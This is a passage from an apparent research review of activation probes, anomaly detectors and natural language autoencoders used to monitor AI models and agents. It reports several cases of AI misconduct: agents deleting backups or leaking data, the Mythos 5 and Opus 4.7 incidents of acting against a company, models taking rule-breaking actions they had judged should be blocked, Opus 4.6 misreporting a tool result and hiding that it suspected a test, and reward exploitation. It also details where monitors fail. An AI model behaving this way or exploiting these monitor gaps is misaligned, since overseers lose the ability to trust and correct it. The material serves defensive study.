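| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
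| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, with familiar conversations included. Across the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Much of that gain came from jailbreaks, which are a form of misuse. Across the other six failures, average recall rose from 28.9% to 34.1%.

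The guard's fall from 90.8% to 31.3% strongly supports the second premise. The evidence for anomaly detection as a remedy is weaker, because every version missed more than 90% of the cases of insecure code and of both kinds of deception about tools. Perplexity did badly on missing tools partly because only a few words in each conversation were surprising, and averaging over the whole text diluted their effect.

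Other ways of improving the guard also had limited success. Combining five guard models didn't help, because they made nearly the same judgements. A model instructed to grade conversations against written principles did worse than the guard overall, though it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other monitor. Training the guard on six of the seven failures and testing it on the seventh clearly improved detection of some failures, including scheming, but not most. A guard built on Qwen2.5 1.5B with both anomaly detectors slightly outperformed a guard 20 times larger without them, but with Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors made almost no difference.

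MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, to test whether harmless novelty causes false alarms. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the baseline cut this to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the failures. A few examples may therefore be enough to reduce false alarms from each kind of harmless novelty, but only after some have occurred and someone has checked them.

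MOOD is indirect evidence about activation monitoring, since the activations came from a guard model reading a finished conversation. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured the activations of the monitored model itself in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agents, built on Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated airline and retail customers and often stopped with a polite message before finishing the task. The detector measured how far the model's activations before each action were from those in successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step.

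The method separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for comparing the text with that of successful runs. It stayed useful when about 30% of the baseline runs were unlabelled failures, but its AUROC fell to 0.624 among runs without any tool errors. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of its alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 10%, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to rank runs for human review. The failures were unfinished tasks, not misalignment, and an agent deliberately hiding something might look quite different.

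### From a new failure to a written rule

Anomaly detection can also help developers discover a failure before release, so that they can monitor for it specifically. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The reference doesn't learn behaviour that those prompts never trigger, so a large gap between the two models' activations suggests a hidden behaviour. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The gap was about 204 standard deviations above the ordinary average on prompts that triggered this behaviour, and 3.7 above on prompts that came close. An auditor could therefore find a hint of the behaviour without knowing the exact trigger.

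Comparing agents' actions can also expose new failures. *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in others. This helped reveal that agents working on Commit0, a programming benchmark, could recover the correct code from the project's version history. This flaw had inflated the scores of five models.

Training a probe for a newly described failure normally requires collecting examples of it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial alternative. It trains one detector to recognise 23 small concepts in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. Operators then combine the concepts into written rules using AND, OR and NOT. This resembles the division of misalignment into 18 indicators, but GAVEL's concepts mostly concern misuse.

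To get examples of a concept, Rozenfeld and colleagues ask the model to think about it while revising a short text, and record the activations as it writes. During use, the detector reads the activations as the model generates text and keeps a list of the concepts that have appeared, usually over the whole conversation. The rule for a scam that impersonates the tax authority is:

threatening AND taxation

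Ordinary tax advice contains only the second concept, and an angry letter to a neighbour contains only the first, so neither sets off the alarm. But the rule ignores how far apart the concepts are, so a model that explained a tax form and later wrote a villain's threats for a thriller would set off the alarm.

On nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on the misuse categories. GAVEL flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics, while the classifier flagged up to 35%. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and these test conversations, which may have made the task easier. On two outside collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL's false-positive rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. It added less than 1% to the time needed to generate each token.

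An operator can add a rule for a new failure without training anything if the existing concepts can describe it. Otherwise, someone has to produce examples of the missing concept, about 300 in Rozenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and retrain the shared detector. They provide a tool that writes the concepts, examples and rules from a plain description. They used 50 misuse conversations per category to set the concept thresholds, so their results don't show how well a new rule would work without any examples of the failure.

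One of their tests is closer to misconduct by the model, which slips promotion of its own services into medical advice. A rule that flagged trust-building together with healthcare caught 73% of these conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4 reading the text. But a model that reassures a frightened patient is also building trust while discussing healthcare, so the rule could flag good medical advice.

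## Finding where in an interaction the breakdown happens

Researchers judged most of the monitors described so far by one verdict per conversation or run. An operator who gets an alarm on a six-hour coding session also has to know which part to read, which command to undo and, if several agents shared the work, which one to stop. This task is localisation in the interaction, and the answer can be more or less precise:

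- A token, which is precise enough to stop an answer mid-sentence, although one token is rarely a breakdown by itself.
- A chunk, which is a labelled stretch that holds one request, action or explanation.
- A turn, meaning everything one party writes before the other replies. An agent's turn may contain dozens of commands.
- A step of a task, usually one action and its result.
- An agent, when several work together.

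A monitor can detect that a session contains a breakdown but fail to locate it. Suppose a session has 100 chunks, and in chunk 60 the agent deletes a customer's backups without permission. One monitor raises an alarm at chunk 60. Another raises its only alarm at chunk 1, because the user's opening message mentions a production database, which sounds risky. Both monitors have caught the breakdown if we score by session, but if we score by chunk, the first has a hit and the second has a false alarm and a miss. A reviewer who follows the second alarm will read an innocent opening message and may dismiss the session. The second monitor will also flag every harmless session that opens the same way.

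### The Iris Cyber Probe

The most detailed test of localisation concerns misuse rather than misconduct by the model. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect harmful hacking requests and harmful help from the company's model, Beam, during long agent sessions.

The researchers used a language model to label the data. It divided each session into chunks at breaks between paragraphs, sentences or blocks of code, then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, taking the earlier conversation into account. When an answer was uncertain, it followed both branches and labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. The researchers trained their recurrent probe on the resulting set of about a million labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

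The test set had 6,282 sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it would flag about 5% of harmless validation sessions. They compared the probe with several text monitors. The best text monitor at this setting was the language model Kimi K3.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
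| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The two monitors are almost equally good at deciding whether a session contains harm, but the probe is better at finding the harmful chunks. In one session, a user presented the destruction of a billing system's data as routine offboarding. The probe did not flag the user's request for an inventory, but it flagged both the later request to overwrite the ledger with random bytes and the agent's compliance. Kimi K3 scored those two chunks 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73.

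Part of the 20-point gap comes from the thresholds, since the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. But the probe still does better at the same false-positive rate. A more serious caveat is that the probe was trained on labels made by the same process that labelled the test set, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The gap therefore partly measures how well each monitor had learned that process's criteria for harm.

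False alarms were rarer in ordinary work. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Text monitors that read whole sessions flagged between 0% and 0.09%.

### Chunk labels and whole-session labels

To test whether the labels caused the localisation, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that were identical except for their labels. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per session, which indicated only whether the session contained any harm. They repeated the comparison at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the probe. The scores below are a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still guessing and 1 is still perfect.

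| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help | Detecting harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.89–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Whole session | 0.60–0.65 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.95–0.96 |

Whole-session labels gave slightly better detection in all three pairs, but much worse localisation, probably because training on them rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful session. If harmful sessions tend to begin with a certain topic, a probe trained this way can do well by reacting to the topic. A probe trained on chunk labels is penalised for that reaction, because the opening chunk is labelled harmless.

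Both probes in each pair used a version of Cunningham and colleagues' softmax-weighted loss. Probes trained with this loss on session labels located harm only a little better than guessing. The method may work better on Cunningham and colleagues' exchanges because they were probably much shorter than these agent sessions.

Chunk labels did not completely solve the problem. The Iris probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions but 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. The probe may still be reacting to the topic, or its state may carry over evidence of harm from earlier chunks. But some of these flags were probably correct, because when Alfano and colleagues read the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

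### When the first alarm comes

The first alarm matters most to an operator who wants to interrupt a session. The Iris probe's first alarm fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 (56%) of the 2,828 harmful test sessions. It came earlier in 279 (10%) and later in 795 (28%), and the probe raised no alarm in the other 168 (6%).

The 93.1% figure for harmful chunks overstates how early the probe detects harm. The probe missed the first harmful chunk in 963 sessions, and these account for more than half of the roughly 1,700 harmful chunks it missed in total. Perhaps first requests are worded more innocently, or perhaps the probe needs to accumulate evidence. Either way, the probe most often misses the chunks where stopping the session would prevent the most harm.

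*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to measure timing. Someone marks the onset *o*, the token where the failure begins. The alarm threshold is fixed in advance on separate data, and the alarm *a* is the first token whose score reaches it. The difference *a* − *o* is negative if the alarm came before the failure and positive if it came after. Two useful summaries are the median of this difference and the share of first alarms that precede the onset. Both leave out failures that raised no alarm, so they need to be read alongside recall.

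The test used repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Loops aren't misalignment, but their starting points are comparatively easy to mark. Even so, when a language model marked the starting points, human reviewers moved 8% to 26% of them, depending on which model had produced the text. The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal responses.

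| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule, Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 0% | 25% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Linear probe, Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Linear probe, Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule has a nearly perfect AUROC, but it can never give advance warning because it raises an alarm only at the last token of a response that has reached the limit. The column for random alarms is needed because a random alarm can easily come before a loop that starts late. Timing transferred badly to kinds of prompt that were absent from training. The Llama probe still caught almost every loop on these prompts, but the share of early alarms fell to 20%.

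The same problem can have more serious consequences in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital system for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. For predictions made before doctors had ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The system may have been reacting partly to those orders.

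### Warning before anything has gone wrong

Early warning differs from detection and localisation because the monitor has to predict from the current activations whether a breakdown will happen.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow a method from the control of robots and aircraft. Engineers define a set of failure states, such as a collision, and work backwards to find every state that leads to one. For a language model, the failure is offensive text. The safety margin sₜ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the text up to token t is offensive. The value of the current state is the lowest margin from now until the end of the response:

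Vₜ = min(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …, s_T)

If the margins of a four-token response are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, then V is −0.2 at all four tokens, even though the text only fails at the last one. Future margins aren't available during live monitoring, so Karnik and Bansal trained a small neural network to estimate V from the activations at layer 20. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate is zero or below.

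The paper reports that the monitor anticipates offensive responses by 7 to 10 tokens on average. The supporting figures, 7.4 to 12.3 tokens across five models, measure how far into the response the first alarm came, not how far ahead of the offensive words. On Llama 2 7B, the monitor caught 98% of offensive responses but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. A second version, trained only on how each response ended, raised its first alarm about three tokens later and flagged 16% of inoffensive responses.

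When monitoring agents, the operator can choose how far ahead to predict failure. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors on agents' text logs to predict whether a run would fail within a set number of further steps. Looking further ahead consistently produced earlier alarms, but on some benchmarks it caught fewer failures. With a long horizon, many steps are labeled risky while the failure is still far off, which makes the training examples noisier. With no limit, the monitor predicts only whether the run will eventually fail. The study covered ordinary task failures, and its monitors did not read activations.

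Activations matter most in models that reason without words. At each reasoning step, such a model feeds its activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so there is no chain of thought to read. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small model of this kind, based on GPT-2, with two trigger tokens. The first made it reason towards an immoral action but still give a moral answer. Adding the second made it give the immoral answer.

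Ramjee trained a linear probe at each of the six reasoning positions to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could also separate prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none, although the model's answers were moral more than 90% of the time in both cases. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first position and fell steadily to 58.3% at the sixth. A monitor that read only the last position before the answer would have missed most of the signal.

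Ramjee's explanation is that the model plans early and then suppresses the plan as it prepares a harmless answer. A simpler explanation is that the probes may have detected traces of the first trigger, which could fade in the same way, because only one group of prompts in each comparison contains it. The result is a good reason to monitor every position, but weak evidence that real misaligned plans are most visible at the start.

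### Is an early alarm a localisation or a forecast?

An alarm before the harmful act may still locate the breakdown correctly if the agent has already done something wrong, such as settling on a plan to break into a system. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the alarm is a forecast. A test can easily confuse the two because its labels determine which alarms count as correct. Alfano and colleagues allowed a chunk to contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as a hit. If they had labelled only the command, the same alarm would have been a false positive.

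Studies differ in how they score an alarm that comes before the first unsafe sentence. According to De Negri and colleagues, the evaluation of StreamGuard, a monitor for harmful text, gives such an alarm full credit. The evaluation of Qwen3Guard gives it none, and a study of hallucination detectors counts it as a miss. Timing results from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking how each one scores early alarms.

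The two claims also need different evidence. A reviewer can check a localisation by reading the flagged chunk and looking for something wrong at that point, while researchers can check a forecast by rerunning the session from the alarm and counting how often a breakdown follows. For example, in Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. An alarm when the model found the company would therefore have been a reasonable forecast, though wrong in almost a third of the reruns.

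In the Mythos 5 incident, the model chose its plan more than 1,000 actions before it published the package. An alarm at that point would locate the breakdown if the operator labels the plan as the breakdown, but would forecast it very early if the operator labels only the publication.

A more accurate forecast can be worse at locating the breakdown. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so the prompt determines the whole response. A perfect estimate of V would then raise an alarm at the first token of every response that turns offensive, whether the insult came at token 5 or token 500, so the alarm's position would not help locate the insult. An operator can reasonably respond to such an alarm by holding the next command or watching more closely, but needs a separate score for each chunk to decide what to undo.

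### Finding the responsible agent

When several agents work together, a monitor can score each one separately, so that each alarm can be traced to a particular agent. The system in *When Agents Go Rogue* does this by measuring how far the activations at the end of each agent's response are from the average for normal responses. The researchers tested it on groups in which they had compromised up to 40% of the agents, using misleading prompts, false tool results or poisoned memories. The system's F1 was 0.92 to 0.95, and it flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents.

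Even those error rates add up in a group. If eight normal agents each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the monitor will wrongly flag at least one of them in about a third of rounds. A false alarm can disrupt the group's work. On a question-answering task divided among five specialised agents, removing flagged agents cut the share of runs that finished from 98% to 68%. The researchers avoided this loss by pushing the flagged agents' activations back towards normal instead.

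It can also be hard to tell which agent a problem started in. A compromised agent's messages change the activations of the agents that read them, and the affected agents come to resemble one another. This makes a spreading attack easier for the monitor to detect, but an agent with a high score may only be repeating what it was told. All the attacks also came from outside, so the results don't cover an agent that was misaligned from the beginning.

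Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, take a stricter approach. They look for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could still have led the run to succeed, and hold the agent that took this step responsible. To get examples with a known answer, they inserted errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. For runs that had failed naturally, they relied on agreement between language models to identify the error. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these examples to read the text of a run as it unfolds. Its estimates of where the error occurred were about three times closer than those of the best commercial model they tested.

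This definition is designed for failed tasks, but a misaligned agent may complete its task while stealing data. For alignment breakdown, the test would have to be whether a correction could have prevented the misconduct.

The decisive point in a breakdown may be an instruction stored in the agent's memory rather than one of the agent's actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes a run in which an agent disclosed information it should have protected. The annotators traced the disclosure back through a series of tool operations to such an instruction. An activation monitor might correctly flag the disclosure, but if an operator blocked only that action, the instruction would remain and could cause another disclosure.

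Sometimes a breakdown has no single location. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation and separates it from cases where the records are incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify. Better records can help in those two cases. In diffuse causation, responsibility lies with the group as a whole because the harm comes from a combination of many actions that were each reasonable. A monitor that scores agents one at a time could therefore rate every agent as normal.

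## Finding where in the network the breakdown arises

Once a reviewer has found the command that went wrong, a developer may want to know which part of the network produced it. The developer can block the command without knowing this, but might need to know it to repair the model. The problem may have begun somewhere other than the layer whose probe works best.

Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the vector after layer 30 is the vector after layer 18 plus everything that layers 19 to 30 added:

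h₃₀ = h₁₈ + u₁₉ + u₂₀ + … + u₃₀

Suppose layer 18 adds 2 units along a probe's direction w, and no other layer adds anything in that direction. Then w·h is 0 after layer 17 and 2 after every layer from 18 on. Probes at layers 18, 25 and 30 can all detect the signal, although only layer 18 added it. Their accuracy depends on how much unrelated variation the residual stream contains at each depth, so the most accurate probe could easily be the one at layer 25.

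The first layer where a probe succeeds is a better but imperfect guide to where the breakdown arises. If that is layer 18, for example, the layer may have copied the signal from an earlier token's vector, or computed it from information that was already present in a form a linear probe can't detect.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can be far from the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small language models to track how deeply brackets were nested. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 98.8%, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it cut the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

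### Present, used or causing the behaviour

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups, and a probe on its activations correctly indicates that the deletion was unauthorised. There are three claims someone might make about this signal:

- The information is present. Activations differ between authorised and unauthorised actions, so a classifier can tell them apart.
- The model uses it. Later layers draw on the information to compute something, perhaps the wording of the agent's report.
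- It causes the behaviour. Changing the information would change whether the agent deletes the backups.

A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the model's activations contain the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use that information. Even if they do, it may not affect the action being investigated. For example, an agent that deletes a file could use the information to write a vague report without it having any effect on the deletion.

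A signal in the activations can help detect a breakdown without being its cause, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires. But changing such a signal would probably not repair the model. The signal may also be less durable than one that causes the breakdown, because further training could remove it without affecting the model's behavior.

### Removing, adding and swapping

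To test the stronger claims, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. One method removes a direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If h = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). A change in behaviour suggests that the model depended on that direction.

Another method adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If this makes an honest model lie, the direction can influence lying. But a large α may produce activations that never occur naturally, so this result doesn't establish that the direction causes lying in ordinary use.

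Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another. They might give an agent two prompts that differ only in whether it has permission, then copy its activation vector at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the agent then behaves as it did in the first run, the information about permission that affects its behavior passes through that layer and token. Repeating this at other layers and tokens maps where that information passes through the network. All three methods need a comparison with random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter what a model does.

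A removal test can easily mislead. Suppose an activation vector has three entries. The first two are both 1 if an action is unauthorised and 0 if it is allowed, and the third is 1 if the action would finish the task. A probe that reads only the first entry is always right about authorisation, no matter which entry determines what the agent does.

| Entry that determines the action | Effect of removing the first entry | Effect of removing the first two |
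|---|---|---|
| First | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |
| Second | None | Behaviour changes |
| Third | None | None |

In the last two rows, the probe is perfect and removing its direction changes nothing. The agent ignores the information only in the last row. In the middle row, it relies on a second copy that the test did not remove.

Jiang uses a two-entry version of this example and proposes a simple check: train a new probe on the altered activations. In Jiang's experiments, the new probe almost always recovered the original accuracy, so removing one direction had not removed the information. A better test removes one direction after another until no linear probe beats guessing, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

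Removing more directions reversed some of the results. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, removing one direction had reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models only slightly. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with about 2% or less for random directions. In most of the runs with pretrained models, some information remained even after the larger removal, so the models may depend on it more than these results show. The models were tiny by current standards, but the logical problem applies at any size.

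A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and separately ranked the features by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both the list for the probe and the list for the answer.

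Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one set of 90 flips, 86 went from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts.

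Researchers can also compare layers by intervening at different depths. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that, at one depth, removing a direction associated with harmful requests greatly reduced refusals, but removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 changed the refusal rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. This shows that the signal affects refusal at the depth where removal had a large effect, but not that it arose there. The effect at layer 30 may be weak only because earlier layers had already encoded the decision in another form.

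### Recognising harm without acting on it

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may comply with one because it failed to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and comply anyway. In a study of misuse, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues argue that the second failure is common and call it a recognition–enforcement gap.

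Researchers trained a small neural network at every layer of open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each network took as input the activation vector of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. In Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to separate after the first layer. Across the models, the separation was strong in the layers roughly 50% to 70% of the way through, with AUROC often above 0.9.

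The main evidence for the gap comes from disguised harmful requests. The disguises reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of the middle-layer probes by only 6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the vectors for the plain and disguised versions of a request stayed roughly constant through the middle layers, then fell sharply after layer 25 of 28. Liu and colleagues conclude that late layers override the earlier signal.

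The measurements don't establish that conclusion. If a model refuses one version of a prompt and answers the other, the activations in its last layers must differ because they lead to different words, whether or not those layers overrode anything. The researchers acknowledge that being able to separate the prompts doesn't establish that the model uses the signal or understands malicious intent. Testing for an override would require changing the middle-layer signal and observing whether refusals returned.

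The training data were also narrow. The harmful examples came from descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were descriptions of scenes at home. The two sets had matching sentence structures, but a probe that works after a single layer may still be responding largely to vocabulary. On a more varied dataset that included tweets, the combined detector's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78.

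*HARC* (2026) provides some independent support for a late gap. It compared the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and found them most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28. This is consistent with harmfulness and refusal becoming separate late in the network, though measuring the similarity between directions is not a causal test either.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, did run causal tests, and they tested the model's own choices instead of users' requests. They gave three open models (24 to 32 billion parameters) simulated office tasks in which the model could take an action that broke the rules. The model either judged the action, answering "allow" or "block", or chose what to do next. In some cases it answered "block" when judging the action but still preferred to take it when choosing.

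The information was still present in the activations when the model chose an action. A probe trained on activations from the judging task also worked on those from the choosing task, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 at the best layers. But a direction that strongly pushed the judgement towards "block" hardly changed the choice of action. At the standard strength, it had only 1% to 4% of the effect of a direction derived from the choice itself. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the second direction was built to change the choice. However, when judgement and action came one after the other in the same text, the judgement direction had no more effect on the action than a random one.

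The researchers got a similar result when they replaced the model's state just before its verdict with the state from a matching scenario under a different policy. As long as the written verdict stayed the same, the preference for the action barely changed. In Mistral, one of the three models, the preference shifted strongly when the swap changed the written verdict. The written verdict apparently influenced the action more than the internal state that preceded it.

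Chen and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each action, not its behaviour over a long task. Their result is still better evidence than Liu and colleagues' that a model can detect a problem without that information determining what it does. This is partly encouraging for operators, because a probe could catch a violation that the model's own judgement fails to prevent.

In a third example, from medicine, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model caught 45% of the hazards in its answers, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Adding a direction to the activations at high strength corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, and made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

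The probe's score probably overstates how well the model's activations represent hazard. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would still have an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Turning activations into words

Probes and causal tests require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce a description without a question. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study:

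1. The researcher picks a token and takes its activation vector h from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with h inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes a few short descriptions of what h contains.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the descriptions and produces a vector ĥ.
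4. Training compares the two vectors. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbaliser earns a higher reward when the error is smaller.

The verbaliser writes nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model reading a given text would be thinking about. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of these summaries.

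The measure of an NLA's success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any Russian, and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

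In another case, testers rigged the model's arithmetic tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an answer, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

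The audit also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. The researchers translated 50 random tokens from each response into descriptions and counted the response if any description referred to being evaluated. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions.

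Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction for awareness of testing and fell when they added one against it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark format would change the same way. The checks establish that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that it is a belief.

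A separate experiment tested for a cause. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the NLA had found something connected to the choice, but the behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

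### Why a convincing description can be false

Training rewards descriptions that allow the vector to be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The rebuilt vectors would be just as accurate, but a person would take each description to mean the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text.

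*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one whose training started from deliberately false summaries. The NLA that started from false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims didn't fit the text. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims fit. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes fitting the text, but only 24% of its claims about specific details did.

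Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. Investigators most want to trust claims about what the model intended, but they can't check these by reading the text, as they can with claims about the text itself.

However, the descriptions aren't just guesses based on the input. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the same verbaliser read activations from three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. It gave a different answer for each version, even though the input text was identical.

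NLAs can miss information that a probe finds. In Denamganaï's test, a linear probe could tell from a model's activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that better NLAs and longer training didn't improve results on a similar test, and they suggest that the activations may contain little of this information. Denamganaï's probe result suggests instead that the activations contain the information but the NLA fails to describe it, though the two studies used different models.

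What an NLA describes also depends on which layer it reads. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint described that motive, while one that read a layer two thirds of the way through described only particular habits that resulted from it. Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads 28 layers at once, so it is less likely to miss something, but its descriptions no longer point to a single layer.

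### What is fast enough to run during use

| Method | Extra work | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at one or more layers | A small calculation; about 50 milliseconds per prompt for Liu and colleagues' detector | During use |
| Removing, adding or swapping activations to find a cause | At least one rerun for each change, and usually many | Afterwards |
| Natural language autoencoder | About 500 tokens of writing for each activation | Afterwards, on selected tokens |

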